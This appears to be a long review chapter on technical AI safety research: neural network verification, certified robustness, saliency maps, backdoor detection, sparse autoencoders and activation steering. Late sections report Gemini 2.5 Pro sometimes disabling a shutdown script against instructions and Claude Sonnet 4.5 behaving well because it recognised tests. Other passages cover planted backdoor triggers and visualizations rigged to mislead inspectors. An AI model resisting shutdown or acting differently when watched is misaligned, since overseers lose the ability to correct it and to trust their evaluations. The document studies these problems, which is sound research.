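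VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which programs try to prove properties of neural networks or find counterexamples. In 2024, eight teams competed on 20 sets of problems, according to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024). The 2026 contest had 13 programs and 30 sets.

| Network | Parameters | Input values |
|---|---|---|
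| Drone controller with a stability test | 275 | 6 |
| Filter for sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 150,528 |

VGG-16 is a full-sized image classifier, though an old one. The contest has 18 problems about it, and some of them let the attacker change only a single pixel. The contest's transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, are much further from anything in commercial use. They have two or three layers and label only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Their designers made them small because full-sized ones were too hard to verify. Llama-3-8B, a small language model by current standards, has about 100,000 times as many parameters. The contest's object detector is also simplified,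 with a much smaller network replacing most of a popular design.

The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The people who propose problems choose ones they think verifiers have some chance of solving, and often remove those that are too easy, so the same rate can't be assumed for the networks people use. A deliberately simple program, included for comparison, solved 46%. Second place went to a verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, so the effort needed to write these tools is falling quickly.

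Bugs in the verification software can also inflate certified accuracy. Programs in the main track gave more than a thousand answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Most came from one unfinished program with a bug in how it reported counterexamples, but an established verifier had 94 and even the winner had one. The organizers include problems with known answers to catch such errors, and eventually want every program to output a proof that a separate program can check.

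### When the attacked picture gets a certificate

Cullen and colleagues argue that even a correct certificate does not make a system secure by itself. A certificate gives a distance within which the network's answer stays the same. Researchers test certificates on pictures whose correct labels they know, so they can use the distance to judge how much an attacker would have to change a picture. Someone running a deployed system doesn't know the correct label, or whether an attacker has already altered the picture.

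A classifier might label a photograph of a dog "dog" with a certified radius of 0.3, then label it "cat" with a certified radius of 0.4 after an attacker adds a perturbation of size 0.8. Both certificates are valid, but the system has only the second one, which doesn't reveal the attack. Cullen and colleagues also give the extreme example of a classifier that labels every picture "cat" with 75% of the votes, which would be useless even though it would earn a certificate for every input.

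The paper also objects that certificates show an attacker where not to look. Earlier work by Cullen and others used them to make attacks more efficient, so the paper recommends showing them only to trusted people, though someone who has a copy of the model can compute them anyway. Rotating or shifting a picture generally falls outside the guarantee. A certificate for one way of measuring perturbations can shrink drastically under another, as the figure of two-thirds of a brightness step shows. The paper's main concern is that companies will hear "guaranteed" and skip other precautions, which it calls security theater.

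The same geometry provides a good answer to the central argument. Suppose a company knows that attackers can't make changes larger than 0.3, and it rejects any answer with a certified radius below 0.3. If an attacker has altered a picture, the original is within 0.3 of the one the company received, so the certificate covers the original too, and the classifier would have given it the same label. The company still can't tell whether it was attacked, but it knows that any attack did not change the label. In the dog example, the attacker succeeded only by making a larger change, of 0.8.

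Cullen and colleagues accept that a model's answer stays the same if attackers keep within the certified limit. An answer that was wrong before the attack stays wrong. The dispute is therefore about whether attackers keep within the limit, and Gilmer and colleagues had found no convincing case in which they would have to.

The paper also considers the reply that partial protection is better than none, and answers that overconfidence could cancel the benefit. That could happen, but the main support is an analogy with data privacy, where critics have accused companies of using formal guarantees as advertising. Finding out whether certificates make engineers careless would require studying engineers.

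In 2025, Cullen and colleagues described certification research as far from ready for practical use, and nobody seems to have documented a certified image classifier stopping a real attack. Bad measurement can't fully explain this, since these defenses largely avoided it. It is harder to say whether the choice of problem or the loss of accuracy matters more, since few companies would install a classifier that mislabels 43% of ordinary pictures even if every attacker stayed within the limit.

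### Aircraft, engines and drones

Proofs make more sense when they establish a property that engineers need. One of the oldest test problems in VNN-COMP comes from ACAS Xu, a system that tells aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It consists of 45 small networks with 300 neurons each, which take five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and score five possible instructions. An engineer writes a rule that matters even without an attacker, for example that the network must never advise flying straight on when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching, and gives a range for each of the five numbers. The verifier then checks every combination within those ranges, which testing could not do.

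There are ten such rules for ACAS Xu, and they lead to 186 separate checks. In the original work, some checks took days and some never finished. The contest now allows 116 seconds for each.

Collins Aerospace contributed another set of problems, about networks with up to 262,000 parameters that predict how long a part such as a bearing or a pump will last. The company wants proofs that small errors in the sensor readings won't change a prediction much, and that predictions move in the right direction as readings change. It wants them because aviation authorities have to approve any software that affects safety. In 2023 Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a joint report on using formal methods for this purpose. But the company describes the networks as a use case for future aircraft systems. Ladner and colleagues don't identify any verified network in service, for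 ACAS Xu or anything else, so this is evidence of serious industrial interest but not yet of adoption.

A proof about a controller also depends on a model of the world. For the drone in the table, the verifier checks that the controller keeps the drone stable, but it uses a small network trained to imitate the drone's physics in place of the real machine. In another set of problems, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using pictures from an image generator instead of a camera. The proof covers every picture the generator can produce within the chosen ranges. If rain on a real lens produces a picture the generator can't, the proof doesn't apply.

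The need for these control proofs came from aviation, so it would be a stretch to credit them to the effort to protect image classifiers. Researchers published the ten ACAS Xu rules in 2017 with Reluplex, an early verifier, before Raghunathan and colleagues certified their digit reader. Today's verifiers are used for both image classifiers and control systems, so work on images has probably made the control proofs faster.

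### What researchers certify in a language model

Nobody can check a chatbot on every possible message. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments, called tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ messages of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier without access to the model's internals would, in the worst case, have to try them all, unless a compact set of rules, such as a grammar, described the messages of interest. The paper also argues that the built-in sensitivity limits used for images are poorly suited to language models, which need to react sharply to small differences in the text.

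Researchers have instead certified smaller pieces. The sentence filters in VNN-COMP detect when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, or asking for medical advice. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the researchers reduce to 30 before passing them to the small filter. The researchers write several rewordings of a sentence, draw a box around the resulting lists of numbers, and use a verifier to try to prove that the filter gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a rewording the researchers didn't think of may fall outside the box.

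Interpretability researchers often study what a part of a model does on one particular input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method meant to prove that such a finding also holds for all sufficiently similar inputs, where similarity is measured by the numbers entering a layer, not by the wording. Its tests on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, used five samples of text and covered attention in the first two layers. Attention determines which earlier words the model draws on. Such a proof could make an explanation more trustworthy, but it places no limit on what the model might write.

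*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest thing to a certificate against jailbreaks. It adapts smoothing to text by randomly replacing tokens in a request instead of adding noise to an image's pixels. A language model acting as a safety detector judges many of these altered versions, and the system averages the verdicts. For a detector based on GPT-4o, Chen, Wei and colleagues proved that a harmful request would still be flagged after an attacker replaced any tokens up to a certain number, which averaged 2.02 over a standard set of requests. When the attacker could change only a block of tokens at the end, a detector based on Llama-3-8B withstood an average of 6.41 replacements.

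These certificates cover the detector, not the chatbot behind it. Much larger radii may not make sense, since Chen and colleagues point out that 20 extra tokens can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, for instance by asking the chatbot to refuse and explain the danger. Someone trying to get past the detector can also change more than two tokens, by rewording the whole request or writing it in another language.

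## Did saliency maps and feature visualizations explain networks?

A verifier can check only the properties that somebody thought to write down. Interpretability researchers hoped to catch other mistakes by showing people why a network gave its answer. If a radiologist saw that a classifier had based its diagnosis on a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray, she would know to ignore the diagnosis, and an engineer could fix the training data.

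Saliency maps and feature visualizations gave some information about networks. But one popular method produced almost the same image after researchers randomized the network's weights, and people who looked at such images often missed the mistakes they were supposed to catch.

### How the pictures are made

The saliency map that Simonyan and colleagues presented in 2013 uses a gradient, much as an attack on a classifier does. If S is the network's score for a label such as "dog" and I is the image, then for small changes

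S(I) ≈ w·I + b,

where w is the gradient of the score. The map shows each pixel as bright as the size of its entry in w, taking the largest of the three color values. A computer can calculate it in a single backward pass through the network.

A gradient describes only tiny changes, which can be misleading. Suppose a score rises with the value of one pixel until that value reaches 0.5, then stays flat. If the pixel is at 1, the gradient is zero and the map shows the pixel as irrelevant, though the score would fall if the pixel were black. A later method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a blank image x̄ and averages the gradient on the way to the real image x:

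(x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα.

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, so the method assigns the pixel 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which equals the full rise in the score.

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass by discarding negative values, which represent evidence against the label, at each ReLU. This produces crisp pictures in which a person can easily recognize the object. The tests below also involve two other variants, Grad-CAM, which stops at the last layer that still keeps track of position and gives a blurry heat map, and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image.

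To make a feature visualization, Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image, kept the network's weights fixed, and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to increase

S(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where the penalty λ stops pixel values from becoming extreme. Images made this way tend to look like noise, so later researchers added constraints that favor natural-looking results. That makes it harder to know how much of the final picture comes from the network and how much from the constraints.

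The 2013 paper's only numerical test of its maps was locating objects. Using the maps gave an error rate of 46.4% in a public contest, better than the 50.0% of the team's previous system, which was trained on hand-drawn boxes, but well behind the winner's 29.9%. This result was useful, but finding the dog in a photograph doesn't prove that the network recognized the dog from its appearance rather than from, say, the grass around it.

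### One word for several goals

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized papers for claiming to make models interpretable without saying what that meant. He found that researchers sought interpretability for at least five reasons: to trust a model, discover causes, know whether the model will work in new conditions, give a human decision-maker more information, and check that the model's decisions are fair.

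These goals need different evidence. Lipton gives the example of a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, because doctors treated those patients more aggressively. An explanation that pointed to asthma would describe the model faithfully, but anyone who concluded that asthma itself lowers the risk and gave those patients less care would endanger them. If trust just means confidence in a model's accuracy, accuracy figures are enough without an explanation.

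Lipton asked researchers to name a goal and show that their explanations achieved it. He also warned that methods designed to satisfy people's sense of a good explanation could produce plausible but misleading ones.

### Scrambling the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the maps depended on the network at all. The researchers took a trained ImageNet classifier and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back until all its learned weights were gone. After each step they redrew the maps and compared them with the originals. In another test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network to memorize them. The network matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of its training images but did no better than chance on new ones.

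The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed the first test because its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. With shuffled labels, its maps changed but still highlighted parts of the image that a person would find plausible.

In Integrated Gradients maps, whether a pixel counted for or against the label became random almost as soon as the top layers' weights were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible. This is partly because the method multiplies by the pixel's value. On a handwritten digit with a black background, every background pixel gets zero importance whatever the weights are, so the digit shows up even if the rest of the calculation is noise.

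Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that finds sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output. A viewer who expects the bird's outline to matter will easily accept a drawing of that outline as an explanation.

### Removing the important pixels

A map can depend on the network and still mark the wrong pixels. Deleting the marked pixels and measuring the drop in accuracy is not a reliable test, because a network trained only on intact images might fail just because pixels are missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore replaced the top-ranked pixels with an average color in every training and test image, then trained new networks on the altered images. If a map had found the important pixels,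 the new networks should do badly.

Retraining raised the ImageNet network's accuracy from 0.5% to 63.5% on images with 90% of their pixels removed at random. Accuracy on intact images was 76.7%. The table shows accuracy with 90% of pixels removed on two smaller datasets, one of bird species and one of food dishes. Lower accuracy means a better map.

| How the method chose the pixels to remove | Birds | Food |
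|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| At random | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradient | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| SmoothGrad, using the gradient | 65.0% | 83.1% |
| SmoothGrad with each map squared before averaging | 12.4% | 8.3% |

All three basic methods did worse than random choice. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worst, though it takes 15 times as many maps. But squaring each map before averaging made it one of the best methods in the study. The squared version tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why it worked so well.

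### Were the tests fair?

Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that a retrained network is not the network the map was supposed to explain. If the original network recognized a bird by its beak, and the map correctly marked the beak, the retrained network could learn to use the wings instead. An accurate map could then get a poor score.

The score also partly reflects how smooth a map is. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) repeated the removal test on CIFAR-10. Accuracy did not drop under Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation until 70% of the pixels were gone, while Grad-CAM and three other methods found important pixels. When the researchers smoothed the maps from one of those methods, its score rose to about Grad-CAM's level.

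*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the weight-scrambling test depends on the images used. In a photograph of a single bird against a plain sky, an accurate map and a drawing of the edges highlight nearly the same pixels. When the paper used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, even guided backpropagation passed the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that scrambling the weights changed the maps from every method it tried that leaves the gradient unmodified.

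These replies answer the criticism that several methods ignore the network, but judging a map by its appearance is still unreliable because a user can't tell from the picture whether the method works in that case. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) later used new tests to choose a method for a network with a known false cue. The best-scoring method was again a squared form of SmoothGrad, this time applied to Integrated Gradients.

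### Did the maps help people?

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted bugs in classifiers and showed people the saliency maps. They trained one network on birds pasted onto skies and dogs pasted onto a bamboo forest. The network then labeled 97% of empty skies and forests as if the usual animal were there, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. The maps highlighted those backgrounds.

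The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, the classifier's answers and the maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend selling the product. With plain gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound classifier and 2 for one that relied on the photographs' backgrounds, so the maps probably gave some warning. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both. Participants firmly rejected classifiers trained on wrong labels, but mainly because they could see that the answers were wrong. The researchers point out that people might rely on the maps more when they can't judge the answers themselves.

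*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) asked people to predict what a classifier would do. They expected it to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. They correctly predicted only 46.9% of its false positives and 36.7% of its false negatives, which is worse than chance. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), a much larger study with 1,150 participants, found that the usefulness of individual methods varied widely across three realistic scenarios.

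*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of such experiments, suggests that much of the disagreement comes from differences in the task. When people evaluated the AI and its answer was correct, maps didn't help or even did harm. When people classified an image with the AI's assistance, as a doctor reading a scan does, maps helped only if the AI was correct. This is a problem for safety, because the doctor most needs help when the AI is wrong. In three of the studies, the maps looked almost identical for right and wrong answers, which is probably why they didn't help when the AI was wrong.

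### What feature visualizations leave out

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people images that strongly excited one part of a network and asked which of two new photographs would also excite it. Participants were right 82% of the time when the images were feature visualizations (guessing would give 50%). When shown ordinary photographs instead, they were right 92% of the time and answered nearly four seconds faster.

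Ten people took part in the main experiment, and a second experiment with 23 people gave the same result. Experts did no better than beginners. The photographs were meant as a simple baseline. Anyone can find such photographs by running a set of images through the network and keeping those that activate the neuron most.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a network's owner can make feature visualizations display anything. They built a unit that responded to feathers in real photographs but whose visualization showed a donut. They added a small classifier that switched the unit's behavior depending on whether the input was a photograph or an image still being generated for a visualization. Applying this method to every unit in the last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could use it to keep a regulator from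 seeing what its network does.

Ordinary networks showed a milder version of the problem. Geirhos and colleagues fed visualizations for a label such as "cat" back into the network and compared the resulting activity with the activity caused by real cat photographs. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the visualizations produced activity about as different from that of cat photographs as photographs of something unrelated would. The activity became more similar only in the last third.

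They also proved a limit on what visualizations can guarantee. A visualization shows where a neuron's response is highest or lowest, which reveals little about its response to other images. Without more knowledge of the network, any rule that predicts a neuron's response f to every image from these two extremes will, for some neurons, be wrong on some image by at least (f_max − f_min)/2. No such rule can therefore guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint.

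That is a worst-case result, and Borowski's participants did far better than guessing. But they had to choose between photographs that activated a neuron very strongly and ones that activated it very weakly, and feature visualizations are most informative at those extremes. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them.

### Finding planted flaws

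A safety inspector usually doesn't know what flaw to look for, so the hardest test of these tools is whether they reveal a hidden one. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, trained 12 normal networks and 24 with some abnormality. They counted an abnormal network as detected if its pictures differed more from the normal networks' pictures than those of any normal network did. All five methods detected the networks trained on very noisy images, but those networks' low accuracy would have exposed them in an ordinary test. None detected the networks trained without one of the thousand image categories, or the one trained on photographs with blurred faces.

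Results on backdoors were more varied. A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden trigger that makes a network give a wrong answer chosen by whoever planted it. Integrated Gradients detected one of six networks with backdoors, while a form of feature visualization detected all six. When the researchers supplied images containing the trigger, all four saliency methods separated those images from others almost perfectly. Saliency methods are therefore much more useful to someone who already has such an image. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) raises the same concern about false cues that the user doesn't already suspect.

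Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet classifier. For instance, a fork anywhere in a photograph could make it answer "cicada". Even when given images that contained a trigger, most of the 16 saliency methods they tested struggled to locate it better than an edge detector did. They then tested nine methods that generate or find images meant to reveal the trigger, including several kinds of feature visualization. They asked 1,000 survey participants to pick the right trigger from eight choices. With the best single method, participants were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

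Methods from research on adversarial examples did best, beating most of the tools that researchers had designed for looking inside networks. These methods create a patch that makes the network give the wrong answer, and the patch often resembles the trigger.

Entries in a contest the following year did better. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that two of five entries identified all four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). Both compared the tampered network with a clean one, which an inspector looking for an unknown flaw may not have. Triggers based on an image's overall style, such as a wood-grain texture, remained very hard to find. Planted triggers may also be easier to find than natural flaws, because networks learn them so strongly.

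### What the program delivered

Saliency maps only partly met their technical goal. Some methods produce maps that depend on the network and mark pixels that matter to its output, and these maps can expose an obvious false cue, such as a bamboo forest. Feature visualizations give people information about what activates a neuron, but less than a few well-chosen photographs do.

Researchers adopted the methods. Casper and colleagues took all 16 saliency methods they tested from a single free software library. Medical researchers have used them too. Adebayo and colleagues mention a system for finding shadows in ultrasound images that relied partly on guided backpropagation, which failed their test. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021), a study of autism, applied saliency methods to recordings of brain activity and checked them by removing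 the features identified as important and retraining the model.

Laws may add to the demand for explanations. Borowski and colleagues note that European law requires them for automated decisions under certain conditions. Lipton had observed that it was unclear what form these explanations should take, or how anyone could prove that one was correct and not just reassuring. A company could satisfy a customer with an inaccurate map, as expected under the commercial explanation, but the legal requirement alone isn't evidence that companies do this.

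There is little evidence that the tools made anything safer. In 2023 Casper and colleagues wrote that people had used them to find previously unknown bugs in comparatively few cases. People may not have needed the tools to find those bugs, since examining a network's behavior on ordinary data can work as well.

Better testing is one lasting result of this research. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier with built-in saliency maps, and its designers scrambled the classifier's weights to check that the maps changed.

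Researchers could have run that check in 2014, when guided backpropagation came out. It needs only a copy of the network with random weights, and it would have exposed the problem with the method. The comparison with an edge detector was just as easy, as was the comparison between feature visualizations and real photographs, which took ten participants. Training a small network on misleading backgrounds would have taken a little more work. Zeiler and Fergus had already covered up parts of images in 2013 to see which parts affected the network's answer.

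For the removal test, however, Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 in all. Few laboratories had the computing power to do that in 2013. Testing whether maps help doctors catch a classifier's mistakes takes even longer, because it requires doctors, realistic cases and a classifier good enough that the doctors would believe it without the maps.

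## Can networks be reverse-engineered, and does safety depend on it?

Saliency maps and feature visualizations show what a network responds to, but not how it computes an answer. The circuits program aimed to recover the whole computation from the weights. Nobody has managed this for a large language model, and by late 2026 the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had turned to more practical work. Some of that work has found problems in commercial models, so even a partial understanding of a network can be useful for safety.

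The original goal may have been achievable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata (2026) argues that researchers stopped studying neurons directly because they misread some early evidence that he had helped produce.

### Why single neurons looked unreadable

In the 2020 essay that launched the program, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied an image classifier called InceptionV1. One of its neurons responded to cars. That neuron's largest weights were on inputs from neurons that detected windows and wheels. The weights formed a rule that a programmer might have written by hand, in which windows near the top of the image patch and wheels near the bottom counted as evidence of a car.

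If researchers could do this for every neuron, they could predict how the network would behave in untested situations. Amodei argues that some high-stakes industries avoid AI because nobody can fully set limits on its behavior, and that better interpretability could help bound the possible errors. But bounding errors requires a nearly complete account of the network, because researchers who understand only half of it may find flaws in that half but can't rule out flaws in the rest.

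The plan ran into trouble with polysemantic neurons, which seem to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In InceptionV1's last layer, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. In 2019 Olah and Cammarata also found a circuit in which the car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog-detecting neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there so that later neurons could recover it.

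This became the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept a pattern of activity across many neurons and letting the patterns overlap. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, whose values may be positive or negative, and has to keep track of dogs, cars and boats. It can use the patterns

dog = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), boat = (−0.5, −0.87),

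which point in directions 120 degrees apart. A later neuron can check for a car by multiplying the two values by −0.5 and 0.87 and adding the results. This gives 1 for the car pattern and −0.5 for either of the others, and a ReLU turns the −0.5 into zero. So two neurons can hold three concepts, as long as the concepts rarely appear together. If a dog and a car do appear together, their patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for dog and car each give 0.5 instead of 1. Larger layers have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

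The first neuron in this example is part of all three patterns, so a researcher who looked at it alone would learn very little. Cammarata compares a network like this to a knot that has to be unfolded before anyone can study it.

### Untangling with sparse autoencoders

Researchers tried to undo the knot with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a combination of a few features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. If h is the list of numbers at some point in the model, the SAE computes

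f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e) and ĥ = W_d f + b_d.

Here f lists how strongly each feature is present, and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from those features. There are usually many more features than there are numbers in h. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

over a large amount of text. The squared difference is the reconstruction error, which is small if the features preserve what was in h. The sum multiplied by λ is the sparsity penalty, which grows as more features switch on. (Researchers usually fix the length of each feature's column in W_d, since otherwise the SAE could shrink every f and make up for it with larger weights.)

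In the two-neuron example, an SAE with a feature for each concept can represent a car using one feature at strength 1. If its features pointed along the separate neurons, it would need two, at strengths 0.5 and 0.87, for a total of 1.37. Both versions reconstruct the activity perfectly, so training favors the single car feature because its penalty is lower. Training needs no labels, so an SAE might reveal concepts that researchers hadn't thought to look for.

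Two results from 2023 suggested that researchers needed SAEs because most neurons were hard to interpret on their own. In Anthropic's study of a small one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started used a language model to explain neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

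But the SAEs lost a lot of information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that replacing a language model's activity at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction usually makes the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit takes SAEs at several layers, which can make the damage worse. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that this seemed true, though the loss is difficult to convert into computing power, and guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

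### What DeepMind's tests found

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). SAEs still worked when researchers applied them to the largest models, and the team found designs that reconstructed a model's activity more accurately for a given number of active features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) later called the choice of this measure a significant mistake. Researchers expected some error, but nobody knew how small it had to be for an SAE to be useful, or which tasks it would be useful for.

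The team learned more by testing SAEs on practical tasks. An ordinary probe, like the one in Anthropic's jailbreak safeguards, can use every number in a model's internal activity, including patterns that match the label only in the training examples. The researchers predicted that a probe built from a few understandable SAE features would avoid these patterns and so work better on text unlike its training data. This prediction was mostly wrong. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model.

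SAEs were better at finding things researchers didn't expect. Researchers used them to discover that models represent whether they know facts about a given person or thing, to extract a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model, and to find signs of planning. Nanda and colleagues concluded that SAEs are powerful when nobody knows what to look for, but that researchers who do know are better off collecting examples of it. In one post in its series *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*, the team announced both its negative results and its decision to give SAE research a lower priority.

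The image robustness program had also spent years improving a score that was a poor measure of its real goal, but the researchers working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) exposed the problem themselves. Their results are evidence against using SAEs as detectors. They don't show whether superposition is real, because an SAE could fail either if it separates a network's overlapping features badly or if the network has few overlapping features to separate.

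### The change of approach

On December 1, 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. Nanda and colleagues explained that this goal still felt far out of reach, while the useful results of recent years had all come from very incomplete understanding. Models had also become capable enough to show worrying behavior that researchers could study directly, and the team thought there might not be much time before AI matched people at most tasks. The team would now choose safety problems first, test its progress on proxy tasks, and use whatever method worked.

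One of its own investigations shows how simple that method can be. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of math problems and told it that it would be shut down before it could finish them. The model could disable the shutdown script on the computer it was using, and sometimes it did, even when told to allow the shutdown. The reasoning it wrote out suggested that this apparent self-preservation came from confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied, so they never needed to look inside the network.

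Nanda and colleagues wrote that they couldn't rule out success for more ambitious projects, given time and investment, and they did not say that everyone should stop. Many researchers have carried on with reverse engineering. The *Reverse engineering* page of the Shallow Review (2025) survey of technical safety research estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on it full time, compared with 30 to 60 on more pragmatic interpretability.

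Dan Hendrycks commented under the announcement that the outcome was "entirely foreseeable". He had been skeptical of interpretability for years, so he had left it out of the 2021 roadmap *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. In the comment, he also blamed a culture of genius worship, naming Olah, for keeping one approach dominant for so long.

The roadmap is good evidence that Hendrycks doubted the program early, but it only omitted the topic and didn't predict how the program would fail. The comment is most convincing about the complete account of a network, which nobody has produced. It is less convincing about the wider effort, because people trained in this research went on to build tools that AI companies use.

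### When Claude knew it was being tested

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behavior, and the measured rate unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. The tests could no longer show how it would behave when it thought the situation was real.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic got around this with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to some concept. A common way to find one is to record the model's activity on texts that involve the concept and on similar texts that don't, then subtract one average from the other. Researchers can then replace the activity h with

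h − αv,

where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength, and the concept should have less influence on what the model writes. With the vector for "this is a test" partly removed in this way, Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behavior about 8% of the time.

The 8% showed that the 0% couldn't be trusted, and Anthropic learned this before releasing the model. But the 8% is not a reliable estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in use. It could be too low, because steering only partly removed the model's awareness of the tests, or too high, because changing a model's activity can also cause odd behavior. Nanda and colleagues regard the case as an example for the field to follow. They also note that SAEs did no better than simple steering at this task, though researchers had partly hoped that SAEs would supply cleaner directions.

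### Putting activity into words

A steering vector is useful only to someone who already suspects what the model is representing. SAEs don't have this limitation, but as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes, their output still needs interpretation. A person or another model has to study the texts that activate each feature and guess what it means.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, kept the idea of rebuilding the activity but replaced the list of features with ordinary text. They make two modified copies of the language model. The verbalizer receives the activity h and writes a few short paragraphs z about it. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to recover h. Training minimizes the average of

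‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. For each h, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and reinforcement learning favors the ones from which the reconstructor gets closest.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle end up using a code that people can't read. To discourage that, the researchers first train both copies on summaries of the text that the model was reading, then penalize the verbalizer for drifting from its earlier style. The pair's score starts at about 0.3 to 0.4 and finishes at 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 means always guessing the average activity and 1 means perfect recovery.

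The method helped Anthropic find a real fault while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activity suggested that it was persistently treating the user as a foreigner whose first language was "really" Russian. These descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not.

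The researchers also tested whether the descriptions matched something that affects the model's output. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet about a carrot, Opus 4.6 seemed to be planning to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse and cheese, turned both versions back into activity, and steered the model with the difference between the two. The model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were strange.

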